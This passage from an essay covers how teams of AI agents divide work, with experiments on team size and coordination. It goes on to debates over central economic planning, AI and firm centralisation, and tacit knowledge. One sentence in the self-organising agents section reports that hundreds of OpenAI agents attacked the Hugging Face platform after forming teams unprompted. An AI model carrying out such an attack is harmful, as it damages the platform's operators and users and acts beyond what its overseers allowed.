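Much of this reasoning does not apply to copies of a machine. The nail-maker could not transfer his speed to a colleague, whereas developers can put whatever a model has learned in training into every copy. One model can also contain knowledge of both medicine and contract law, so it does not face the choice of what to study that Jones's inventors did. Babbage's argument about wages applies less directly, because a copy costs the same to run per word whether the question is hard or easy. A company could still give the easy steps to a smaller, cheaper model.

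Smith's point about changing tools applies better. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A copy working on one part of a large program has less room for the other parts, and when it changes jobs it has to read the new material. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a group of agents could get round this limit by dividing a problem among its members. The group would then gain from dividing the work even if every member had the same abilities.

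In Becker and Murphy's terms, copies may have a low λ, because they can exchange information quickly, but they may also have a low θ, meaning that they gain little from dividing the job. Suppose λ is 0.1 and θ is 0.05, so that doubling the team raises each copy's output by only 3.5 percent before subtracting the output lost to coordination. The best team then has about five members, each producing 10.3, while a copy working alone produces 9.9, so fast communication adds little to output.

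But those figures are for output per copy, and total output can still be very large. A thousand copies, each working alone on a separate job, will produce a thousand times as much as one. Genewein and colleagues think today's groups of agents often gain in this way, because their specialisation is often superficial. A developer tells copies of the same general model to act as a designer or a tester, or the agents sort themselves into roles.

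One reason specialisation might come to matter more is that, among people, it frees resources that can support further specialisation. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with every scientific text available to him. A copy of a machine does not need food, but the computers it runs on need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, which some person or machine has to supply.

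Genewein and colleagues also think copies may need fewer layers of management, since a machine in charge could in a literal sense talk to every employee. But it would also have to take in the replies, and if 2,500 workers each sent a 1,000-word report, it would have 2.5 million words to read. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the context window of GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, as one million tokens, which are fragments of text usually a little shorter than words. A manager with that limit would need summaries, and the people or machines writing them would have to decide what to leave out, much as middle managers do now.

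### Experiments on teams of agents

A team may do better than one agent because it uses more computing. To separate this effect from the benefit of working together, *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the team's score by the best score that one agent can reach with the same resources. A result above 1 means the members gained something by working together. The design of *Avalon-M1* (2026) includes another control, in which eight agents attempt a task without communicating and the same model then reads their answers and chooses one. If eight agents that can delegate and exchange messages do better than that, coordination has added something beyond the benefit of eight attempts.

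*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. In the independent design, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without checking them. In the centralised design, a lead agent assigned the work and checked the results. In the decentralised design, agents debated one another, and the hybrid design combined a lead agent with some direct discussion. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task and design, each with about the same total budget of text. The table shows the average success rates for a single agent, and how much better or worse the best and worst teams did by comparison.

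| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents on average across all results. The transcripts show why the financial and Minecraft results differ so much. In the financial work, one agent could read the news, another could read a company's filings and a third could study its operations, while the lead agent combined their findings. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to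 a third. The third agent could have checked the recipe and inventory itself, so the team used its budget on unnecessary messages.

Teams also tended to do worse wherever a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. Of Kim and colleagues' findings, this one held up best in their statistical checks. As models improve, some of today's reasons for using teams may therefore disappear, though people will presumably also give better models harder work. Their formula, which uses features of the task and the model, picked the best of the five designs in 87 percent of the cases they had set aside for testing. It predicted the scores themselves much less well, explaining about 37 percent of the variation.

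Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for teams with a lead agent. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused in the transcripts, not the number of wrong answers. Independent agents failed on 63 percent of tasks on average, compared with 54 percent for teams with a lead agent and 53 percent for single agents. Checking one another's work therefore helped, but failure was only about 1.2 times as common without it.

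Kim and colleagues also tried something close to Babbage's idea of matching skill to the step. On the web tasks, a weak Anthropic model leading strong ones scored 0.42, while an all-strong team scored 0.32. The equivalent mixtures of OpenAI and Google models did worse than their all-strong teams. In all three families, strong workers helped more than a strong lead agent.

The fixed budget makes this a fair test of organisation, but it puts teams at a greater disadvantage than they would face in practice. The average trial allowed only 4,800 tokens, a few pages of text, so each member of a team had few tokens to reason with. A company with a valuable problem could pay for more. The teams were also small, with up to four agents in most trials and up to nine in some, and the models date from 2025.

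Larger teams run into the overhead that Brooks described. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of one to 32 agents build web applications, such as a shop and a library catalogue. Token use per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose. An agent that does almost nothing also lowers the average, so eight is not necessarily the best size. Total token use rose throughout, so larger teams would be worthwhile only if they finished sooner or built something better, which token counts don't measure. Wu and colleagues then tried a structure borrowed from Brooks, in which a coordinator hands out the work and specialists talk directly to each other only when their tasks require it. It was similar to other systems in application quality and token use, but took longer.

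A hundred agents can work as one big team, as several smaller teams, or alone. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares these arrangements using copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and finds that several medium-sized teams do best. When agents work alone, only the best attempt counts, so adding an agent can never lower the score, but the returns diminish quickly. Twenty lone agents achieved between 60 and 94 percent of the improvement that about a hundred did. Between ten and twenty agents, each additional agent raised the score by 1.27 percent for teams and 0.64 percent for lone agents. At equal cost, teams of ten of these small models overtook agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Teamwork therefore brought gains that repeated attempts did not, and it could partly make up for weaker members.

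These results do not settle what a million agents could do. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that extra agents mostly add speed, by solving many problems at once, and add much less ability to solve harder problems. He thinks that even billions of copies of today's models would struggle to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless they get better at dividing up those problems. He also says there is less experimental data than he would like. Extrapolating from a hundred agents to a billion means guessing about a group ten million times larger than any in the data.

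Finishing a job faster usually takes more computing in total. If ten agents working continuously finish in a third of the time one would take, they use more than three times as much computing. Genewein and colleagues cite Ord's essay *Swarm scaling* (2026) among studies of this tradeoff. Another option is to let one agent reason for longer, and which option is better may depend on how long the reasoning runs. In a forum comment, Ord guesses that returns to longer reasoning would drop somewhat once an agent had filled its context window and had to compress what it had written so far. Beyond that point, adding agents could become the better use of money, because each has its own context window.

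### Agents that organise themselves

Most of the agents in these experiments worked within a structure that researchers had designed. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown explains in the Understanding AI newsletter article *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* that the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach goals together. The agents then work out their own structure for each task. The hundreds of OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 had formed teams and divided the work without being told to. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had together solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days.

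This weakens any conclusion drawn from agents that had never practised working together. Ethan Mollick, who teaches managers, had expected that people would have to design organisations of agents as carefully as they build companies. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, he writes that he was wrong and that organising work is one more thing AI can learn to do. Still, one solved problem cannot show how much coordination helped the 10,000 agents. Measuring that would also require giving the problem to 10,000 agents that could not communicate, and to a single agent with the same total computing power.

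The translation of Bun, which Genewein and colleagues list among recent results, is a more ordinary piece of work. Bun is a program that runs code written in JavaScript. In July 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used about 50 agent workflows to translate it from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. The 500,000 lines average 10,000 per workflow, far more than a person could carefully translate in under two weeks.

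Translating a program is unusually easy to divide. The old program shows what each part of the new one has to do, so agents can work on many parts at once, and anyone can run both versions and compare the results. As with de Prony's tables, somebody had already decided what the finished product should be. The port is good evidence that machines can take over a large, well-defined project that would have occupied a team of programmers, but weaker evidence that they can design such a program, when the parts do not yet exist and one decision can change all the others.

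Better machines may also make human teams smaller. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives a mathematical model of people working with AI. In its example, *n* people share a job of 5,000 units of work, and the figures fit the formula

time = 5,000*a*/*n* + *b*·*n*,

where *a* is the human effort per unit and *b* is the cost of coordination. Without AI, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, so the best team has 100 people and takes 100 units of time. With AI that makes people ten times as fast, *a* falls to 0.1, the best team has about 18 people, and the job takes about 55 units. Part of that result comes from an assumption that faster work needs more coordination, which raises *b* to 1.5. If *b* had stayed at 0.5, the best team would have had 32 people and taken 32 units of time. Becker and Murphy's teams grow when coordination becomes cheaper, but here there is simply less human work to share out.

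### Does intelligence grow as a society?

Some researchers expect organisation to matter more than the ability of any single model. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that intelligence has always grown through new forms of social organisation, and that it will grow "like a city" rather than as one enormous mind. On this account, primates' intelligence increased with the size of their groups, not with the difficulty of their habitats. Language then let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. Sumerian grain accounting worked even though the scribe who kept the accounts did not understand what the system did for the economy as a whole.

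They expect the next step to involve eight billion people and eventually trillions of AI agents, in changing combinations. An agent facing a difficult problem could make copies of itself, give each copy part of the problem and combine the results. Any copy could divide its own part in the same way. For this to work at scale, they want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. Their model for these institutions is a courtroom, which functions because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills those roles.

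Part of their evidence comes from inside single models. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), an earlier paper by Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others, examined models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning often resembles an argument among several people, with a proposal, a challenge to it and a later reconciliation. When the researchers strengthened this conversational pattern, the models did better on hard problems. The pattern also increased when they trained basic models with rewards only for correct answers. Models first trained on examples of reasoning written as conversations improved faster than those first trained on monologues.

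These experiments are good evidence that disagreement helps a model reason, but weaker evidence that a society of separate agents would help. The voices share one memory and can read everything the others have written, so they have almost none of the coordination problems that hurt the Minecraft teams. If one model can hold a useful debate with itself, that may even be a reason to use fewer agents. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a single conversation has no real hierarchy or division of labour, and they propose building systems that do. An equal-budget test of the kind Fan and colleagues propose could show whether those systems do better.

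In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, the network scientist Petter Holme doubts that groups of AI agents would repeat the success of human society. Groups can make people more foolish as well as more intelligent, and he sees examples daily in public debate about AI. He also thinks the diminishing returns to academic research show that collective intelligence does not scale well. Perhaps it was once strong enough to produce the knowledge that people now feed into AI, and collective stupidity has since caught up. In that case, a society of agents trained on that knowledge might get little further than people have.

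Holme offers this as a possibility and says that nobody yet knows which story is right. Diminishing returns in research are weak evidence for it, because Jones's burden of knowledge could produce them even if scientists organised themselves well. That burden might be much lighter for a machine that can learn from a whole library in training. Kim and colleagues found that the same models did much better on company accounts when working together but much worse on Minecraft walls, so their results do not support a general rule in either direction.

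Holme also suggests abandoning arguments from analogy with human society, since developers may take AI in a direction that no longer resembles it. In a courtroom, a human judge and two lawyers bring different training and experience to a case, so each may notice what the others miss. Copies of one model already lack that variety, and if they fill all three roles, they may all make the mistake that the separate roles are meant to catch.

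## Dispersed knowledge and the price system

Unlike de Prony's calculators, who did not have to decide which tables France needed, people in an economy have to decide how many phones, pencils and lorries to make and how much of the world's copper should go into each. These decisions depend on dispersed knowledge, meaning facts about local conditions, needs and opportunities that are spread among many people, with no one person knowing them all. Market economies cope with this largely through prices. Economists have argued for about a century over whether a central authority could cope without markets, and a single machine in charge of production would be such an authority.

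### How a price carries news

The economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) gives the classic account of what prices do. Hayek argued that society's problem is to make good use of knowledge that no one has in full. If one mind knew every resource, every technique and everybody's wants, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of logic.

Hayek granted that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he was more concerned with "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which flats are free this week. Someone in a factory knows that a machine is idle, or that the storeroom has enough stock to last through a strike. Hayek thought such facts were as useful to society as better techniques, but only if the people who know them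 make or help make the decisions.

These facts matter because circumstances change. A supplier fails to deliver and another steps in, or a factory roof suddenly needs tiles. If nothing unexpected happened, planners could keep to one good plan for years. Sending statistics to the capital does not solve the problem, because statisticians have to combine things that differ in place and quality. Regional statistics may show two hundred tonnes of coal, but a power station cannot use it if it is on the wrong side of a flooded river.

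Hayek concluded that people on the spot should decide. But they also need to know how their decisions fit in with everyone else's, and he used tin to show how they find out. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody invents a profitable new use for tin. Less is left for everybody else, and the price rises, say from $30 to $36 a kilogram. A toymaker whose best substitute costs the equivalent of $33 now switches to it, while a solder manufacturer whose best substitute costs $50 goes on buying tin. The firm that can replace tin more cheaply therefore gives it up, though neither firm knows what made tin scarcer or anything about the other firm. The switch then raises the price of the substitute, and its other users economise in turn.

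Tens of thousands of people may use less tin while only a handful know why. Hayek compared a producer watching prices to an engineer watching a few dials. Nobody needs to see the whole economy, because each person's view overlaps with other people's, and information passes from one person to the next.

In *I, Pencil*, Leonard Read (1958) applied a similar idea to a single product. Like a phone, a pencil depends on people in many places, including loggers in Oregon, graphite miners in Ceylon and the growers of the loggers' coffee. American factories made about 1.5 billion pencils a year, yet Read claimed that nobody on Earth knew how to make one. Most of the people involved worked for the things their wages would buy, not for the sake of pencils.

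Read's pencil example does not fully support his conclusion that government should remove obstacles and leave people's creative energies alone. It shows that pencils get made without a mastermind, but not that a mastermind would fail to make them. It also combines two kinds of ignorance. The president of the pencil company may not know how to refine graphite, but textbooks explain it, and a language model may have learned it from them. But nobody can learn from a textbook whether this month's graphite has left port, which is the kind of fact Hayek had in mind.

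Real prices also fall short of the ideal. Hayek acknowledged that the adjustments are never perfect and that the system works less well when prices are rigid. The statistician Cosma Shalizi adds, in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), that a price is all a decision-maker needs to know only under absurdly extreme conditions. Prices also reflect people's wants only to the extent that they have money to spend, so a hungry person with no money has almost no effect on the price of bread. A machine planner would therefore not need to be perfect to match real markets.

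### Three objections to a central planner

People object to central planning on three grounds. The calculations may be too large even for someone with all the facts. The facts may be impossible to gather, as Hayek argued. And without real exchange, some of the facts may never come into existence.

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises made the argument about exchange in 1920, and it became part of the socialist calculation debate. As Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) explain in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, he held that genuine prices for machines, mines and other capital goods can form only if people own them privately and trade them. For example, an electricity company can make a cable from copper or from a thicker strand of aluminium. Engineers can work out how much of each metal the cable would need, but not which metal society can better spare, because that depends on everything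 else people could do with both. In a market, the company can compare the prices of the two metals. A state that owned every mine and factory would never buy the metals from anybody else, so on Mises's view it would have no real prices to compare.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange accepted in the 1930s that planners need prices that reflect scarcity, but he thought they could find them by trial and error. A planning board would announce a price for each good, then raise it after a shortage and lower it after a surplus. Suppose that at a price *p*, factories ask for 2,000 − 8*p* tonnes of copper a week and mines offer 200 + 10*p*. The board knows neither formula. It starts with a price of 80, finds that factories want 1,360 tonnes and mines offer 1,000, and raises the price by 1 for every 36 tonnes of shortage. That takes the price to 90, where the shortage is 180 tonnes, and then to 95, where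 the shortage is 90 tonnes. The price approaches 100, at which both sides want to trade 1,200 tonnes.

Lange's method answers part of Mises's objection, since the board gets a usable price for copper without anyone trading mines. But if demand and supply shift every day, the board may still be correcting last month's shortage when the next one begins. The managers of the state mines would also have to respond to prices as profit-seeking owners do, though they would not keep the profit.

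The method also assumes that somebody has already listed the goods. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, notes that the debate also concerns the discovery of new products, production methods and forms of organisation. Before anyone had sold a phone without keys, no survey could have reliably established how many people would buy one, because the customers did not know either. Somebody had to risk money on making it. If such a guess is wrong, the investors lose their money and the factory does something else. The board can correct the price of an existing phone, but a shortage of copper will not lead it to try a kind of phone that nobody has thought of.

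### The size of the sums

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed how to treat planning as a problem that a computer could solve, using a method now called linear programming. The planner gives every product a weight that reflects its value, then lists what each production process uses and how much of each resource is available. The computer searches for the quantities that produce the greatest total value with the available resources.

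Shalizi asks how much work this would take. For a plan with *n* quantities to choose and *m* limits to respect, the best guarantee he gives for the number of arithmetical operations is proportional to

(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) · *n*² · log(1/ε),

where ε is the error that the planner will accept. If *m* is much smaller than *n*, the number grows roughly as *n*^3.5. Shalizi takes the size of the problem from the economist Alec Nove, who wrote that the Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, counting each type of ball bearing and each size of brown shoe separately. That gives

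(12,000,000)^3.5 ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly the speed of the fastest scientific supercomputers, would need 6 million seconds, or about 70 days. This leaves out the precision factor, log(1/ε), which is about 14 if the planner accepts an error of one part in a million. Including it raises the time to more than two and a half years.

However, these figures, including the 70 days, are upper limits rather than forecasts. They cover even the hardest problems of that size, and most practical problems are much easier. Shalizi reports that by 2012, good commercial software could handle 12 or 13 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer. A desktop that performs 10¹¹ operations a second for five minutes uses 3 × 10¹³ operations, about two hundred billion times fewer than the formula gives. A list of 12 million products was therefore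 already manageable when Shalizi wrote.

Shalizi saw geography as the difficulty. A winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the two as different products. With only a thousand locations, 12 million quantities become 12 billion. Multiplying *n* by 1,000 multiplies the work by 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion. He generously supposed that a computer could solve the smaller problem in one second. The larger one would then take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

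Faster computers change this result considerably. Scaling up the desktop's 3 × 10¹³ operations gives about 10²⁴ for the larger problem, which a machine doing 10¹⁸ a second could finish in less than two weeks if programmers could keep all of it busy. (Shalizi doubts in a later post that they could, because an economy's constraints probably do not split neatly among processors.) But a plan should also specify when each thing is due. Including fifty-two weekly dates multiplies the work by another million, which turns two weeks into tens of thousands of years. The exponent of 3.5 is for the worst case, so the real growth may be slower. Still, the computing time ranges from minutes to thousands of years, and it depends more on how finely the plan distinguishes times and places than on which computer runs it.

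### Adding up a plan and choosing one

Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argued in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993) that modern computers had made detailed planning possible. As Fernández Salguero summarises it, they proposed to plan in physical units, keep accounts in hours of labour, and balance outputs against inputs by repeated correction. Most products directly use only a few others, so a table of what every product needs is sparse, meaning that almost all its entries are zero. A computer can start with a guess at total output, compare the result with what the plan requires, correct the guess and repeat.

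Shalizi examines this claim in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), a reply to readers who had cited Cockshott against him. If each product uses *k* others on average, the work grows only as

*k* · *n* · log(1/ε).

With 12 billion products and places, 100 inputs for each and an error of one in a million, the calculation takes about 1.7 × 10¹³ operations. The desktop that needed five minutes for the small planning problem could do this in about three minutes if it had enough memory for the table. Fernández Salguero's own test was also fast, with ninety rounds of correction on a table of 2,600 products taking less than a hundredth of a second.

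Shalizi accepts that the method is fast but says it does a different job. It adds up the resources a plan needs once somebody has decided how much of everything to make and has chosen one recipe for each product. The electricity company would already have to know whether to use copper or aluminium. Choosing between recipes is what linear programming is for, and the adding-up is at best one step that the planner would repeat many times while searching for a plan. (Shalizi had not read Cockshott and Cottrell's book. He was replying to a 1990 paper by Cockshott, and he says that some of Cockshott's later papers do state the full problem but do not discuss how much work it takes.)

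Linear programming also produces prices. Along with the plan, the computer calculates how much more value the economy could produce with one extra tonne of copper. Economists call this a shadow price, and it would let the planner compare copper with aluminium even if nobody had bought or sold either. To that extent, Mises's objection fails if the planner already has the data. Hayek himself wrote that even a single mind that knew all the facts would have to use such numbers. But according to Shalizi, no known method finds the shadow prices with less computation than finding the whole plan, so a planner who set only prices and left the rest to firms would not save any.

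All these calculations assume that doubling the inputs doubles the output. The same algorithms still work if production gradually becomes more expensive as it grows. But many activities have a fixed cost before they produce anything. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and most of its fuel whether it carries two passengers or two hundred, and an airline can't run half a flight. No general method solves large problems of this kind efficiently. Nove counted nearly 50,000 industrial establishments in the Soviet Union. If planners only had to decide which to open and which to close, there would be 2^50,000 possible plans, a number with about 15,000 digits. Software can rule out most of them without checking each one, but it may not be guaranteed to find the best plan in a reasonable time.

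Markets do not find the best plan either. Shalizi points out that fixed costs also undermine the theorems used to show that markets allocate resources efficiently. He mentions a result by Rob Axtell in which trading in pairs brings prices close to a stable set, with work that grows as the square of the number of goods. A thousand times as many goods then require a million times the work, rather than 30 billion times. But the resulting prices depend on who happened to trade with whom first, and they lack some of the properties of the prices a planner would calculate.

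A machine planner that only had to equal an existing economy would therefore have an easier task than the one Shalizi describes. He replies that accepting a slightly worse plan saves little work, and he suspects that finding a good enough plan is as hard in general as finding a nearly perfect one. But a real planner could start from last year's production, which was feasible then, and improving it here and there may be much easier than finding the best plan from scratch. Although the computation objection is strong against a perfect plan, it is much weaker against one that only has to match the current economy.

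### Can headquarters know what the shop knows?

A planner with unlimited computing power would still need accurate figures. A factory manager who understates what the factory can make will get an easier target, and Shalizi knows of no good mathematical remedy for lying. Planners also need to know how much people value a towel compared with a lab coat. Kantorovich avoided this question by taking the proportions of goods as given, but somebody still has to choose them. A market gives producers continual feedback, because they can see what sells. Shalizi thinks an equally good alternative is conceivable, but in 2012 he wrote that nobody had proposed one.

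Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask whether AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can do would change this. They use a model of ownership within a business to work out who should then make the decisions. In one example, a headquarters deals with the managers of two cafés. Their contracts cannot cover everything, so how hard each party works depends partly on what it could earn if negotiations broke down. A manager who owns the café and its ovens could carry on alone, and therefore has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat.

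The model gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the three could join the business. There are six orders. A manager joins before headquarters in three of them, immediately after headquarters in one, and last in two. The manager's contribution when joining last is the same whoever owns the cafés, so it does not affect the comparison. Now take as one unit the value that a manager's extra effort adds when working with headquarters and one café. Coordination between the cafés multiplies this value by λ if headquarters owns both. A manager who works alone gets only a fraction α of it, and needs to own the café to get even that. The manager's reward for extra effort is then λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do. Central ownership gives the stronger incentive when

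λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager alone can achieve a fifth of what they could with headquarters, coordination has to make their effort at least 1.6 times as valuable. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can be better even below this threshold.

The model represents Hayek's argument by assuming that nobody can separate a manager's knowledge from the manager. An oven is worthless to headquarters without the manager who knows what to bake in it, so when headquarters works with only one manager, owning the other café brings no benefit. The factor λ then drops out of the comparison, and it is always better for the managers to own their cafés. AI can change this by turning the manager's knowledge into data that headquarters can store and copy. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, this knowledge includes some skills that people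 find hard to describe but that AI may learn from records of their work. Once the knowledge can be separated from the manager, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

AI also changes how much headquarters can take in. Suppose there are *N* cafés and headquarters can process information about only *K* of them. The threshold becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) · (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, a headquarters that can process ten of them needs λ to be above 12, while one that can process all 100 needs about 1.2. This difference comes partly from a severe assumption that the manager of a café that headquarters owns but cannot process gets nothing for working with headquarters. A real company could let that café run itself, so the size of the effect is less believable than its direction.

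Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their early evidence comes mostly from American retailing. In the 1980s, the Mrs. Fields chain installed a system that decided when each shop should mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to give out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest retailers had less than 15 percent of the market in the 1970s and have over 40 percent today. Across the private sector, the equivalent share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

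This is reasonable evidence that better information can move decisions to the centre of a firm. But most of the change came before language models, and mergers or cheap imports could also have made large retailers larger. In the one example where a language model made the key decisions, a model from Anthropic ran a small shop, failed to make a profit and made some absurdly bad choices. Walmart's success counts against Hayek's claim that much local knowledge must stay local. It doesn't answer Mises's objection, because Walmart's planners have market prices to plan with: they can see what suppliers charge and what customers will pay at rival shops.

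In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Avi Goldfarb argues that the same technology could decentralize decisions. Much unwritten knowledge is already at headquarters. A café chain's central office knows about marketing and supply chains, while local managers often follow a manual. If AI makes the central office's knowledge available to everyone, an independent café owner may be able to forecast demand and manage stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge could move this way, but they expect the benefits of coordination to favour centralization wherever the parts of a business depend heavily on one another.

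Goldfarb replies that firms can get coordination without central ownership. Online marketplaces such as Amazon's and Shopify's provide payments, delivery and data analysis to millions of small sellers, who still decide what to sell. He also cites an experiment in which individuals using AI matched teams without it. His argument depends on many people having access to the best systems, and he points to how quickly generative AI spread. By late 2024, 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used it. He grants that whether access stays this wide will depend on competition and regulation.

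Both sides cite a prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman that one person will run a billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see this as centralisation, because one person would make all the company's decisions. Goldfarb thinks it could equally be decentralisation, because one person could compete with a large corporation. Markets would survive either outcome, since larger firms and many tiny ones would both still buy and sell at prices. Goldfarb also says he has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about whole economies from a model of a firm.

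### A planner against two markets

Fernández Salguero examined a computer program in which a planner and a market each run the same invented economy. Each simulated world has 150 sectors, ten regions and seven groups of people with different needs. The planner receives demand figures that are wrong by about 3 percent on average, calculates what every sector must produce, and gives priority to essential goods. In the market, 140 firms adjust their output to their expected profits over ten rounds, while prices rise with shortages and fall with surpluses. A second version of the market has smoother prices and larger emergency supplies. A separate part of the program scores the results on eleven kinds of harm, including shortages, inequality, pollution and corruption, and combines the scores into a single loss.

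| | Planner | Market | Improved market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, ten main worlds | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Average loss, five further worlds | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Essential demand unmet after a fuel shock | 8% | 78% | 67% |

The planner had the lowest average loss in all fifteen worlds and in a hundred more that Fernández Salguero generated as a check. The program also searched for combinations of disruptions that would make the planner lose to the improved market, and found none. In the closest case, the planner's loss was about 4 percent lower than the improved market's under the scoring weights least favourable to the planner.

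Fernández Salguero does not conclude that planning is better. The program assigns the 140 firms to the 150 sectors at random, so many sectors get none. In the world he inspected, 61 sectors were empty. In a real market, unmet demand would attract new firms to those sectors, but the program does not allow firms to enter. The planner covers every sector without paying to build anything. It knows each sector's capacity and what each sector needs from the others, while the market's firms do not buy their inputs from one another. The program also sets the planner's rights violations to zero in advance.

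For the knowledge objection, the most serious flaw is that the program gives the planner a slightly blurred summary of each region's hidden local information, when Hayek's question was how a planner could get that information. Innovation also appears only as a penalty that grows with the disruption, and neither firms nor the planner can invent a product or a new way of making one. Fernández Salguero acknowledges this and proposes letting firms and the planner search for new technologies, make irreversible investments and learn from their failures. The existing results support only the narrower conclusion that static calculations of this size are easy and that a rule giving priority to essential goods works well when the planner can see what people need.

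### What would defeat each objection

To defeat the computation objection, someone would have to produce a plan for a whole country, with places, dates, alternative recipes and fixed costs, and revise it as fast as conditions changed. The plan would have to do at least as well as the existing economy, but it wouldn't have to be the best possible. The objection is weakest for rebuilding from little, since a small settlement makes fewer things. With 10,000 products, *n*^3.5 is 10¹⁴ operations, which a desktop doing 10¹¹ operations a second could perform in about 17 minutes, or within four hours with the precision factor included.

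The knowledge objection needs a test in real workplaces. A company could run some of its smelters entirely from headquarters, leave others to their own managers, and compare them over several years. Weeks when something unusual happened, such as a crack in a furnace lining, would matter most. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that systems trained on past data can fail in rare situations, so good average results would not be enough.

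If machines ran the economy independently, a machine would inspect the cracked lining instead of a foreman. It could send headquarters everything its sensors had recorded, whereas a person cannot pass on everything they have observed. The facts would still start out scattered, and some would be out of date when they arrived, but headquarters could collect far more of them than any Soviet ministry could. It would still need to know what people wanted, so as long as the economy served human customers, it would have to ask them, watch what they chose or predict it.

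The objection about exchange and discovery is the hardest to test, because the evidence would take years to collect. A planner would have to fund new products and methods without market prices for capital, abandon the failures, and do at least as well over time as competing investors. Shadow prices would not be enough, since a computer can calculate them only for resources and production methods that somebody has already entered.

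Machines might also avoid the problem by trading with one another, since all three objections concern a single planner. A market of AI agents with separate budgets could use prices much as people do. But if one company owned all the agents, payments between them would only move money between the company's own accounts. Mises would then have the same doubt about those prices as he had about a state selling copper to itself.

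## Skills and know-how that are not written down

Tacit knowledge is skill that a person can exercise but cannot fully put into words. For example, sensors in a smelter could alert a distant headquarters to a cracked furnace lining, but somebody would still have to know how to mend it. The foreman may have learned the repair by watching an older foreman, and he might find it hard to explain to a manager, let alone to a machine. The more production depends on tacit knowledge, the less a machine can learn about making things from published material.

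### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi developed the idea in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he summed it up by writing that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was cycling. Cyclists who start to fall to one side steer towards that side, and the turn pushes the bicycle upright again. For a bicycle that leans at an angle θ and travels at speed *v*, the curve that balances it has a radius of

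*r* = *v*² / (*g* · tan θ),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. At 5 metres per second and a lean of five degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. At half that speed it is about 7 metres. Cyclists make this adjustment constantly, but hardly any of them could state the rule, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off.

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that the term "tacit knowledge" covers three things. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, perhaps because they want to keep it secret, assume that everyone already knows it, or haven't noticed that it matters. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body. Cyclists cannot use Polanyi's rule for balancing, for example, because human brains are too slow to work out the curve before the bicycle falls over. Collective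 tacit knowledge belongs to a community. To ride through traffic, a cyclist has to know when drivers will give way, which differs between cities and changes over time.

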